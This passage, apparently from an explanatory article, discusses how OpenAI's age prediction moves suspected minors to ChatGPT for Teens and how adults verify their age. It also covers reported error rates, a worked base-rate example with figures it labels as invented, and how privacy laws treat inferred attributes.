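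If the system judges that an account belongs to a minor, OpenAI moves it to ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August 2026. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), this version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. It also limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay, and shows no ads.

Adults who end up there by mistake keep their accounts and receive an email asking them to verify their age. They can do so through Persona, a company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only age information. Once users verify their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on their accounts.

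OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but doesn't give an error rate on these pages. Sherwood News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. It is unclear how often the system mistakes adults for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving up more personal data to correct that error. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's similar system also flagged many adults as minors.

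Such mistakes are hard to avoid when adults far outnumber minors. Suppose that 5% of a million accounts belong to minors and that the system correctly identifies 88% of them, or 44,000. If it also misjudged 5% of the adults, it would move 47,500 adults to the teen version, and they would hold more than half of the accounts there. The 88% follows from the reported 12%, but the other figures are invented.

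Some adults would probably be mistaken for teenagers more often than others. A teacher who often asks about homework, for example, might seem more like a teenager than an accountant who asks about tax. Asking adults to correct the mistake with a selfie may be reasonable for the sake of protecting children, but OpenAI should publish how often they have to do so.

### Inferred attributes in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include a guess about a customer's income. Dash and colleagues found personal data in only 28% of the ChatGPT memories. That looks like an undercount, because even "User likes Nirvana" relates to an identifiable account holder. The regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and gives people the right to correct errors and to object to profiling for direct marketing.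 It is less clear how the accuracy rule applies to probabilities. If a customer labeled "high-income" turns out to be poor, the label is wrong, but a 51% chance of a high income may still have been a good estimate. In the United States, California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a consumer profile as personal information. A New York law from 2025 requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, though the notice doesn't tell customers what the seller guessed about them.
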